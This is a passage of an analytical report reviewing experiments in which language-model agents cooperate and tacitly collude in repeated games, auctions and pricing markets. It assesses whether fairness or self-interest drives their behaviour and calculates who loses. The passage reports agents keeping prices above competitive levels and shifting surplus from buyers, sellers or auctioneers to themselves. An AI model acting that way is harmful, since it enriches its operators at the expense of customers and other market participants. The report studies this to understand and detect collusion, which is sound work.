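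### Gemini agents in two repeated games

Yao and colleagues make the most direct claim that fairness sustains cooperation between language-model agents. They tested copies of Gemini Pro (they cite the documentation for version 3.1) in the bidding game described earlier and in a Cournot game, where firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. In their version, agent i chooses a quantity xᵢ and earns

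xᵢ(bᵢ − X),

where X is the total quantity and bᵢ is what a unit is worth to the agent.

With two agents and b = 15 for both, the Nash equilibrium of a single round is 5 units each, and each agent earns 25. Their combined earnings are highest at 3.75 units each, when each earns about 28.1. If one agent deviates from this, its best quantity is 5.625, which earns it about 31.6 and leaves the other with 21.1. In an indefinitely repeated game, selfish agents could sustain the lower quantities if δ were at least 0.53. Guilt of β = 0.2 would lower this threshold to about 0.34.

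Yao and colleagues used three kinds of prompt:

- **Single-round:** The agent should maximise only its current-round payoff, which led to the Nash equilibrium.
- **Multi-round:** The agent should maximise its total payoff over a stated number of rounds. Agents changed their moves very slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first moves.
- **Cooperative:** The agent has the same long-term goal, but the prompt also explains how both sides can gain and recommends a strategy.

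When the prompt did not give the number of rounds, the agents wavered between short-term and long-term play, and the results depended heavily on the model. Yao and colleagues ran three successive ten-round trials of the bidding game with the cooperative prompt. The agents lowered their bids, which reduced the network operator's revenue, and ended close to the highest joint payoff.

In the Cournot game, both agents started at the Nash quantity of 5.0. The first cut its quantity to 4.0 in round 2 and then to 3.75. The second then cut to 4.0, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75. Yao and colleagues then took control of the second agent to test how the first would respond. They raised the second agent's quantity to 5.625 in round 6, and the first agent retaliated by going back to 5.0. In round 7 they cut the second agent's quantity to 2.5, below the cooperative level, and the first agent returned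 to 3.75.

Cooperation declined toward the end of the game. In round 9, one agent raised its quantity to 4.5 while the other stayed at 3.75. In the final round, an agent chose 5.25, the selfish best reply to a quantity of 4.5.

Cooperation broke down under two other conditions. Agents with slightly different values of b still chose the same quantity, but when the difference was large, they switched abruptly to selfish best replies. Groups of more than two agents cooperated if they could see each other's moves, but behaved erratically if they could see only the total.

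### What the weights θ and γ measure

To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues assume that an agent maximises

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θ · (estimated payoffs of the others) − (γ/2) · (sum of squared distances between its action and theirs),

where πᵢ is its own payoff. An agent with θ = 0 ignores the others' payoffs, and one with θ = 1 counts them as much as its own. A higher γ pulls the agent's quantity towards the others' quantities.

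For the first agent in the Cournot game with b = 15, the best choice satisfies

15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ − γ(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

In round 2, x₁ was 4 and x₂ was 5, so the equation becomes 2 − 5θ + γ = 0. Yao and colleagues report that θ is 0.4, a value that depends on assuming γ is zero. But γ = 3 and θ = 1 also satisfy the equation, so one observed choice cannot determine both weights.

Yao and colleagues' account of retaliation has the same problem. In round 6, the first agent chose a quantity of 5 against 5.625, and the equation reduces to γ = 1 + 9θ. They set θ to zero and get γ = 1, which they interpret as a loss of trust and a punitive dislike of inequality. A fully trusting agent with θ = 1 and γ = 10 would have made the same choice. So would an agent that returns to the Nash quantity after a defection, which is a standard way for selfish players to sustain cooperation.

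In round 7, the reported weights do not satisfy the equation. Yao and colleagues give θ = 1 and γ = 0 for an agent that chose 3.75 when the other agent chose 2.5, but an agent with those weights would have chosen 5.0. The reported weights would be right only if the other agent had also chosen 3.75.

The paper also proposes a rule for how θ changes over time, under which θ cannot exceed the fraction of rounds remaining. In a ten-round game, that rule limits θ to 0.2 in round 9, but the paper calculates a value of 0.6 from the agent's choice. The weights at best loosely describe the agents' behaviour.

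### Did fairness cause the cooperation?

Yao and colleagues base their claim about fairness largely on the reasoning that the agents wrote before each move, but the cooperative prompt had already supplied much of that reasoning. It advised the agents to lower their bids by the same factor, signal cooperation, match low bids, and punish exploitation with high ones. An agent that followed this advice would appear fair and forgiving whatever its own preferences. Yao and colleagues print this prompt only for the bidding game, so the Cournot agents may have received somewhat different advice.

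In one published piece of reasoning, an agent mentioned self-interest more prominently than fairness. It had bid 0.1 in the bidding game against an opponent's 0.2 and earned about 0.57, half of what the opponent earned. It decided to stay at 0.1, noting that it was still earning more than the 0.50 it had earned at the start and that both could earn 0.90 if the opponent matched its bid. It also mentioned equalising profits, but a Fehr–Schmidt agent with α = 0.6 would have valued that round at only 0.23 because of the gap in earnings.

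An agent with θ = 1 prefers the largest total payoff, however unequally it is divided, and the weight γ penalises differences between the agents' actions. Neither weight measures fairness as a payoff gap or ratio. When both agents have b = 15, equal quantities also produce equal payoffs, so the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for equal quantities from a preference for equal payoffs.

Yao and colleagues report that agents with slightly different values of b still acted alike, which suggests that they were matching quantities. Suppose b is 15.5 for one agent and 14.5 for the other. If both choose a quantity of 3.75, they earn 30 and 26.25. Agents that cared about equal payoffs would have adjusted their quantities to narrow that gap.

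Self-interest can explain why this matching stops when the difference between the agents' values grows, even if the agent with the lower value feels no envy. In the same example, the agent with the higher value would earn 30.25 in the Nash equilibrium, slightly more than the 30 it gets from matching. If the values were 20 and 10, it would earn 100 in the Nash equilibrium and at most 50 from matching.

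The erratic play of agents that saw only totals also has more than one possible explanation. An agent's payoff depends only on its own quantity and the total, so Yao and colleagues argue that a fully rational agent needs no other information and that a notion of fairness must be built into the models. But these agents did not know how many opponents they had, so they could not calculate the cooperative quantity, which is b/(2N) for N agents with the same value. They also could not tell who had defected, which makes it hard to reward or punish anyone.

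The decline in cooperation near the end is the clearest evidence against a fixed fairness preference. An agent that cooperated because of a preference against being ahead would still have that reason to cooperate in the last round. These agents stopped cooperating once they had no future payoff to protect.

The evidence is also thin, because Yao and colleagues show individual runs instead of averages over many repetitions, and they give no figures for their claim that other models with long context windows produce similar results. A better test would remove the strategic advice and give the agents unequal values, so that equal quantities, equal payoffs and the largest total payoff each required different moves.

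### Cooperation among agents told to be selfish

Agents can cooperate even when their instructions leave little room for fairness. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played each game three times, and each model made more than 8,500 decisions.

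In single-round games, all the recent models defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. In the table, a score of 0 means that payoffs were as low as if everyone had defected, and 1 means as high as if everyone had cooperated. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

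| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their past moves shown | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, with the moves of their past partners also shown | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation lets players have a third party move for them, following a plan they know in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. A player that delegates then can't be exploited.

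A contract changes the payoffs. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1, and cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does. Guilt of β = 1/3 or more would also remove the incentive to defect against a cooperator, but the contract works even on agents without guilt. In the experiment, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, and the agents voted on which proposal to use.

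Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasons into 15 categories. The models most often cited self-interest and equilibrium play, and almost never a dislike of inequality. This shows that they can cooperate without giving fairness as a reason. However, the prompt told them to maximise their own points, and they may reason differently without that instruction.

Tewolde and colleagues found that raising the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9 made little difference to cooperation between fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma. All three values are above 1/2, the critical discount factor above which selfish players can sustain cooperation in this game, so the result doesn't show that the models ignored the future. A value below 1/2 would better test whether the models respond to the probability of another round, and whether guilt lets some of them cooperate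 where selfish agents could not. In one experiment, people who gave more in a dictator game also cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only when selfish players could not have sustained cooperation.

### Differences between providers, and the last round

The developer and version of a model can affect cooperation more than the rules of the game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, which usually lasted ten rounds, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

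Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. If a company updates its agent, the new version could therefore stop cooperating with long-standing partners.

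The exact rankings are less certain. Nine of the leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies and completed each pairing once. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection, so its average depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so different opponents do not explain its low score.

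The study concludes that cooperation and bargaining are separate traits, because models demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the surplus regardless of how often they cooperated. If both traits came from a fairness preference, the more cooperative models should have demanded less. But these demands come from games between models, and Anthropic's four most cooperative models did not play in them. The study also reports that Anthropic's models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones, so the two traits may not be entirely separate.

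Behaviour in the last round is more informative about motives. With the study's prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with Fehr–Schmidt preferences cooperates in the last round only if β is at least 0.4 and it is confident enough that its partner will cooperate too. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 per cent until the ninth and dropped to zero in the tenth, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro. This matches the final-round defection that Yao and colleagues observed in Gemini Pro.

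*Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) shows that a player with no concern for fairness may cooperate early in a finite game to pass as one that has it. An observer therefore cannot tell from early cooperation whether an agent cares about fairness.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57 per cent of final rounds. This fits a fairness preference better, and fairness and mutual benefit appeared in their written reasoning to the end. *Fairness in Repeated Games* shows that cooperation throughout a finite game can be an equilibrium for fair-minded players when the stakes in each round are very small. However, the Claude models may instead have cooperated because they did not reason backwards from the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in this study but defected in the single-round dilemmas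 that Tewolde and colleagues ran, where it was told to maximise its own points. Its cooperation evidently depends on the instructions, the repetition or both.

### Equal shares as a default

Agents may also keep cooperating because they contribute an equal share by default. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game in which six players each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. The target is 120 units, so an equal share is 20 per player. If the pool ends below the target, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

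When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Contributing that much is sensible at high risk, but below p = 1/2 the group would do better on average by contributing nothing. Even at zero risk, when contributions were wasted, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 20.9 units on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, Qwen3-235B 18.0 and Grok 4.20 37.4. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing.

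Fehr–Schmidt preferences cannot explain contributions at zero risk. Giving up one unit reduces a player's lead over the others by at most one unit, which is worth at most β to the player. Since β is below 1, the player loses more than it gains. Huynh and colleagues suggest the equal split may be a focal point, an obvious choice that players settle on without communicating. Deleting the prompt's two hints about equal shares did not reduce contributions. When the prompt said only the agent's own cash payoff mattered, zero-risk contributions fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, but Grok still contributed 36.7.

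This default made groups fragile when different models played together. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, with nearly every copy contributing exactly 2 units per round. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had not contributed extra to cover the gap. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 contributed more than their exact share, so they could make up for the shortfall.

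The models responded to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. Huynh and colleagues also placed single agents among five scripted partners who always contributed 0 units or always contributed 4. The agent's contribution could not affect the outcome in either case, yet no model consistently contributed nothing. Qwen and Grok kept contributing even after the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, since the prompt did not show the running total.

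*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence against a stable preference. Five models each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with all payoffs multiplied by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. Like the larger surpluses discussed earlier, this scaling should not affect a selfish agent or one with Fehr–Schmidt preferences, though it could affect a share-based agent.

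All five models responded to changes in the stakes, but in different ways. Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27 to 91 per cent and was lowest at small stakes, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as the stakes rose. At the two smallest stakes, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Han and colleagues could not tell whether the models were reacting to the size of the numbers or to how they were written.

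### What happens when the better earners spread

Companies may replace agents that earn little with agents that earn more, and the effect on cooperation depends on how the companies compare earnings. In simulations by Tewolde and colleagues, replacing agents this way nearly eliminated cooperation in single-round games but raised it to almost 100 per cent with repeated play, mediation or contracts.

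Huynh and colleagues found that population size also affects which models selection favours. Within a single group, a player that contributes less than the others always earns more, whatever happens to the group. When they compared earnings only within one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At 90 per cent risk, the selected groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that formed many different groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly an equal share.

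Equal division can also spread among agents that have no preference for it. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model, without language-model agents. In each round, a proposer offers 50 or 5 per cent of the surplus, and at the same time the responder demands one of those amounts. If the demand exceeds the offer, both get nothing. Some players always make the same choice, while others copy their partner's previous one.

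Suppose a responder starts by demanding half and then copies the proposer's last offer. A proposer that always offers 5 per cent gets nothing in the first round and 95 per cent in every later one, so its average payoff is 0.95δ. A fair proposer gets 0.5 every round. The low offer therefore pays if δ exceeds

0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53.

Patience helped to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it undermines equal division, because a patient proposer can gain by repeating a low offer until the responder gives in. If the responder always demands half, low offers earn the proposer nothing, however patient it is.

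Mandal and colleagues also simulated many generations, starting with populations in which everyone behaved unfairly. With 50 proposers and 50 responders, fair pairs became dominant at δ = 0.3. At δ = 0.9, unfair pairs were more common, and equal division survived mainly where proposers copied the last demand and responders never lowered theirs.

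## When does cooperation between agents become collusion?

Cooperation between agents becomes collusion when it raises their profits at the expense of someone else in the market. Experiments on fairness often record only the agents' own payoffs, which don't show whether anyone else lost as a result. Market experiments do record high prices, but they seldom test whether fairness affects them.

### Who pays for the agents' gains

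Yao and colleagues count only the agents' payoffs in their two games. The table below also includes outsiders' payoffs. Its figures were calculated for this report using the payoff formulas, and Yao and colleagues do not report them.

| Game | Party | Nash equilibrium | After both agents cut back | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding (bids cut from 0.5 to 0.1) | Two bidders | 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
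| | Network operator | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| | Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cournot (quantities cut from 5 to 3.75) | Two buyers | 50 | 56.25 | +6.25 |
| | Sellers | 50 | 28.125 | −21.875 |
| | Total | 100 | 84.375 | −15.625 |

In the bidding game, the lower bids only transfer surplus from the operator to the bidders. The bidders always use the full capacity and value it equally, so the total surplus stays at 2 whatever they bid.

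The Cournot figures depend on whether the agents are sellers or buyers. Each agent earns xᵢ(15 − X), where xᵢ is its own quantity and X is the total. Suppose the agents are two buyers who value each unit at 15 and pay a price per unit equal to X, because sellers supply more only at a higher price. When each buyer cuts its quantity from 5 to 3.75, the price falls from 10 to 7.5. The sellers' surplus, the amount they receive beyond the least they would have accepted, is X²/2. The sellers lose 3.50 for every 1 that the buyers gain, partly because some mutually beneficial sales no longer happen.

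The same formula also describes two sellers with no production costs who face a price of 15 − X. The cut in X then raises the price from 5 to 7.5, and customers lose the 21.875. If X instead measures crowding on a shared fishing ground, the agents' restraint harms no one. Yao and colleagues' term "social optimum" is accurate only in the fishing case.

A loss to outsiders may not be enough to make the agents' conduct collusive. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that some definitions also require firms to know that a price cut will bring punishment. High prices can also have causes other than collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) tested whether agents punished deviations and whether their high bids depended on concern for the future. Two of the markets showed signs of tacit collusion, although bids stayed above the competitive level even when the agents became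 short-sighted. In a third, prices were high but neither sign appeared, so the study attributes those prices to the agents' market power.

### How an equal split can help agents collude

Agents that collude tacitly have to settle on one of many outcomes without discussing it. In the Cournot game, any two quantities that add up to 7.5 give the agents the highest joint payoff, 56.25. Each agent then earns 7.5 times its own quantity and benefits if that is more than 25, its Nash payoff. Both agents benefit if each quantity is between about 3.33 and 4.17. If each expects the other to want an equal split, both can move to 3.75 without negotiating.

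An equal split also requires the least patience from identical agents. If one deviation ends cooperation for good, selfish agents can keep producing 3.75 each when their discount factor δ is at least 0.53. If they instead produce 3.5 and 4, the agent producing 3.5 earns 26.25 per round but could earn 30.25 for one round by deviating, so it cooperates only if its δ is at least 0.76. The other agent needs a δ of only 0.38, but collusion lasts only if both agents cooperate.

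Equal quantities also make deviations easier to recognise. An agent that produces 3.75 and sees its rival produce 5.625 knows at once that the split is no longer equal. If the agents had settled on unequal quantities, each would have to remember or infer the right difference to recognise cheating.

An agent that dislikes earning less than its rival has an extra reason to punish. When Yao and colleagues raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, the other agent's most profitable reply was about 4.69. It chose 5 instead, which lowered its own profit by about 0.1 and its rival's by about 1.8. A Fehr–Schmidt agent would prefer 5 to 4.69 if α, its aversion to earning less than its rival, were above about 0.06, so even mild envy would make this threat credible. But a selfish agent might have made the same choice.

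Auction theory has an extreme example of selfish bidders benefiting from an equal split. In *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2022), two bidders can each add a bid of zero for half the supply in the first round. If both do so, the auction ends immediately, each gets half and the seller gets nothing. The bid is safe because a bidder can still ask for more if the auction continues. This strategy is an equilibrium if the bidders are similar enough, and it depends on an obvious division that both will accept.

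### When an equal split gets in the way

Agents with different costs may be unable to collude if they insist on equality. Suppose the second seller in the seller version of the Cournot game has a cost of 3 per unit. In the Nash equilibrium, the low-cost seller produces 6 units and earns 36, while the other produces 3 and earns 9. If they produced equal quantities, the low-cost seller could earn at most 28.1. Equal profits would also give it at most 28.1, because the joint profit cannot exceed 56.25. The low-cost seller would therefore rather compete than accept either arrangement.

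Both sellers can gain if each cuts its output by a sixth, which keeps their quantities at a 2:1 ratio. They then produce 5 and 2.5 units and earn 37.5 and 11.25, while their customers' surplus falls from 40.5 to 28.1. Selfish sellers can sustain this if δ is at least about 0.51. Agents that aim for a proportional target ratio could therefore collude where agents that aim for 1:1 could not. The cooperative prompt's advice to lower bids by the same factor is similar, because it leaves the bidders' shares unchanged.

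Unequal firms may disagree about how to divide profits fairly, because several ratios are plausible. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes this as a bargaining problem that firms must solve in addition to agreeing on total output. Equal profits are an obvious solution only for identical firms, and tacit collusion failed in earlier experiments with unequal ones.

Language models have nevertheless kept prices high in unequal markets. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents ran firms of different sizes in three independent experiments. Every firm earned at least its Nash profit, and the smallest earned more than twice its Nash profit. The leading firms made most of the output cuts that raised the price for everyone, so the smallest firm may simply have benefited from their restraint. Profits were neither equal nor proportional to what each firm would earn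 under competition.

Agents can also divide products instead of sharing each market. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that agents selling several goods could each come to monopolise particular ones. Two agents that each take a whole market might earn the same overall, but an experimenter who looked at only one market would see a completely unequal split and could miss that their total earnings were equal.

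### Prompt wording and the fear of price wars

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents each set the price for one firm in every period. The firms' products were similar but not identical, so a lower price attracted some of the other firm's customers. After each period, an agent saw both prices but only its own sales and profit. It did not know the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program, and it could not send messages. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

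Each unit cost the firms $1, after adjusting for currency. The Nash equilibrium price was about $1.47, and joint profits were highest at a price of about $1.92. In December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect profitability. The other included the point that a firm usually sells more when it prices below its competitor.

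Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. The prompt that emphasised profitability led to higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, while the one that mentioned undercutting led to an average of about $1.69. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profitability prompt, the average price was $1.79.

If both firms move from the Nash price to the price that maximises joint profits, their combined profit rises from about 44.6 to 67.5 per period. Buyers' surplus, calculated with the standard measure for this demand formula, falls from about 71.5 to 32.7, so buyers lose about $1.70 for each extra dollar the firms earn.

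To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the plans each agent wrote for its next period. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by an average of $0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by $0.038.

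This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the text and observed a different price. But the effect is small compared with the $0.45 gap between the Nash price and the joint-profit price. The intervention also erased the agent's notes on its other insights. Fear of price wars contributed to high prices, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

Fish and colleagues also found that agents lowered their prices slightly after a rival did, and they interpret this pattern as a scheme of rewards and punishments. With the profitability prompt, when the rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's price was about 1 cent lower in the next period. About half of any change in an agent's own price carried over from one period to the next. These estimates imply that if the rival kept its price 10 cents lower, the agent's price would eventually fall by about 2 cents.

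That response appears too weak to deter undercutting. When both firms charge $1.80, each earns about 32.7. If one permanently cuts its price to $1.60 and the other gradually drops to $1.76, the firm that made the cut ends up earning about 34.7. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than the small price changes behind these estimates. Still, the agents may have kept prices high partly because they did not search hard enough for profitable cuts.

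Such a weak response is also not evidence that the agents insisted on equality, because the firms had the same costs and quality, and an agent that wanted equal profits would have matched its rival's price. In another experiment, Fish and colleagues gave one agent the profitability prompt and the other the undercutting prompt. The first agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but it still charged more than its rival and earned less.

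Fish and colleagues plot how the two firms divided the profits, but their analysis concerns prices and price wars rather than fairness. The agents could not see each other's profits, which also limits what we can infer about fairness from their behaviour. In 12 further runs per prompt, one firm had a better product. That firm charged more and earned more, but both firms still charged more than the Nash price, so high prices evidently did not require equal prices or profits.

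Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits did not solve the problem. With this instruction added to the undercutting prompt, the average price across 12 runs was $1.685, almost the same as before. The agents' plans were about 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as they were without the instruction. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the agents consider it more, even though the instruction told them to give it less weight.

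Prompt wording mattered in auctions too. Two GPT-4 bidders valued an item equally, and the higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Bidders earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the prompt emphasised the savings from low bids, but 0.6 per cent when it emphasised the higher chance of winning from high bids. As in the bidding game, the bidders gained exactly what the auctioneer lost. If these figures are profits per bidder and round, the auctioneer received about 77 per cent of the item's value with the first prompt and 99 per cent with the second.

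### How fragile are high prices?

Agents that differ may find it harder to coordinate. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a similar pricing game and mainly a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They varied the discount factor stated in the prompt (δ = 0.95 for patient agents, δ = 0 for short-sighted ones) and whether an agent could see its rival's past prices. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. They later repeated the main conditions five times each with GPT-5 mini.

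| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1: price relative to $1.47 | GPT-5 mini: price relative to $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | About 0% | −29% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile, since either kind of difference lowered prices. This held for both models, but unequal pairs of GPT-5 mini agents still charged more than equally patient DeepSeek agents. Differences between agents therefore do not necessarily protect buyers from high prices.

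GPT-5 mini's prices also show that high prices do not always mean a successful cartel. The patient pair charged about $2.31 on average, well above the $1.92 that would maximize their joint profit. If both firms charged exactly $2.31, the demand formula implies that each would earn about 23.9, barely more than the 22.3 it would earn at the Nash price, while buyers' surplus would fall from 71.5 to about 11.

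Self-interest could explain the high prices of the patient DeepSeek agents without any preference for fairness. Selfish firms can sustain a price of $1.80 if their discount factor, δ, is at least about 0.26 and they permanently return to the Nash price after any deviation. The prompt gave these agents a δ of 0.95. Their written reasoning often mentioned stability and avoiding price wars, which selfish firms could also want.

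Either self-interest or fairness could explain the effect of hiding past prices. Keppo and colleagues argue that an agent that cannot see price cuts cannot threaten to punish them. It also cannot tell whether its rival is sharing the market fairly. In the run they describe in detail, the agent without this information kept its price at about $1.60, while the better-informed agent settled at $1.55. The demand formula gives them profits of about 24.8 and 27.7, respectively, so the better-informed agent evidently used its advantage instead of sharing the market equally.

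Differences in model size barely affected prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices were still 21 per cent above the Nash level, although agreement took an average of 458 rounds instead of 195. In the run they describe, the larger model settled near $1.75 and the smaller one near $1.80. These prices imply profits of about 34.3 and 30.0 respectively, both much higher than under competition. The smaller model kept its price high despite earning less than the larger one.

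Keppo and colleagues found that using different algorithms prevented stable coordination. They paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning agent, an older kind of program that learns by trial and error which price earns the most in each situation. Prices ended 2 per cent above the Nash level when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8 per cent above when it kept learning. Variety among language models may offer less protection. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which used language models as both buyers and sellers, found that groups of sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collusion than groups running on one model.

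Keppo and colleagues measured how close the agents' prices were to each other and how far they exceeded the Nash level. Neither measure shows whether the agents cared about equal profits. An experimenter could test this by showing each agent both firms' profits and offering it a way to raise joint profits that would leave it further behind the other firm.

### More competitors

The more agents share a collusive profit, the less each has to lose by undercutting. Suppose several suppliers can do a job at the same cost, and a client pays a margin of m above that cost as long as nobody undercuts. A supplier that gets a share s of the jobs earns an average of sm per round. It can take almost the whole margin once by undercutting slightly, after which competition eliminates the margin. Cooperation pays if

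sm/(1 − δ) ≥ m, that is, if δ ≥ 1 − s.

When N suppliers share equally, the threshold is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two suppliers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. An unequal division raises the threshold for whoever gets the smallest share. An equal split is therefore the easiest division to sustain for any number of suppliers, but it becomes harder to sustain as that number grows.

Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studies how bidders collude without an explicit agreement in repeated Dutch auctions, where a platform raises the payment it offers until a bidder accepts. For example, a delivery platform might raise the fee for a job until a courier takes it. The job pays more if all the couriers wait longer, but each is tempted to accept just before the others.

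Several language models obtained payments above the competitive level in small auctions without sending messages. They returned to competitive behaviour as the number of bidders increased, as Tolety's model predicts. Some coordinated by accepting at an obvious moment, and others followed patient strategies that tracked the theoretical incentives. These results concern the timing and level of payments, and an obvious moment to accept can serve as a focal point even if no bidder cares how the profits are divided.

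Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek sellers from two to five. They compared every price with $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, but the Nash price falls as more sellers enter. The last two columns of the table instead use the Nash price that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise over $1.47 | Nash price for that number | Rise over that price |
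|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

The corrected figures weaken the claim that competition returns with five sellers. The five sellers' prices never met the convergence criterion in 1,000 rounds, but they were about 15 per cent above the competitive level. The true gap was probably larger, because the $1.51 figure averages the lowest price in each run's final round.

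Buyers fared worse with three sellers than with two. The three agents charged $2.00, exactly the joint-profit price for three sellers under this formula. They may have reached this price because a round number is easy to agree on. They took 208 rounds on average to settle, only slightly longer than two sellers, while four sellers took 542.

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) reports a similar effect in older algorithms. In first-price auctions with a discount factor of 0.99, collusion between Q-learning bidders was harder with three bidders than with two, but it returned when the discount factor rose to 0.999. Both values are far above the two-thirds that the simple formula requires for three bidders, so learning to coordinate was probably a bigger obstacle than impatience.

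*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a 2003 theoretical model in which similar firms, frequent interaction and greater transparency all make tacit collusion easier. Transparency may also help agents that want equal shares, because they can see when another agent takes more.

### When agents can send messages

Agents could not talk to each other in any of the experiments by Fish, Keppo and Tolety. Messages make coordination easier because agents can propose a price, agree on shares and explain a deviation. Collusion through such messages is explicit rather than tacit, as *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

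*Shall We Team Up* (2024) distinguishes cooperation from collusion in a pricing experiment. Two agents set prices for identical goods, and in one condition they could discuss any topic three times per round. The paper identifies a cartel by explicit price agreements in these conversations, and counts similar prices between the competitive and cartel levels as spontaneous cooperation. Similar prices alone are weak evidence of an intention to cooperate, since competitors facing the same costs and customers may charge similar prices anyway.

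A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes agents that used a message channel extensively. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. The prompt told each agent to maximise its profit and explained how to send messages, but did not suggest coordinating or require the agents to communicate. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and rated how anti-competitive each game was on a ten-point scale. The share of games scoring at least 7 ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4.

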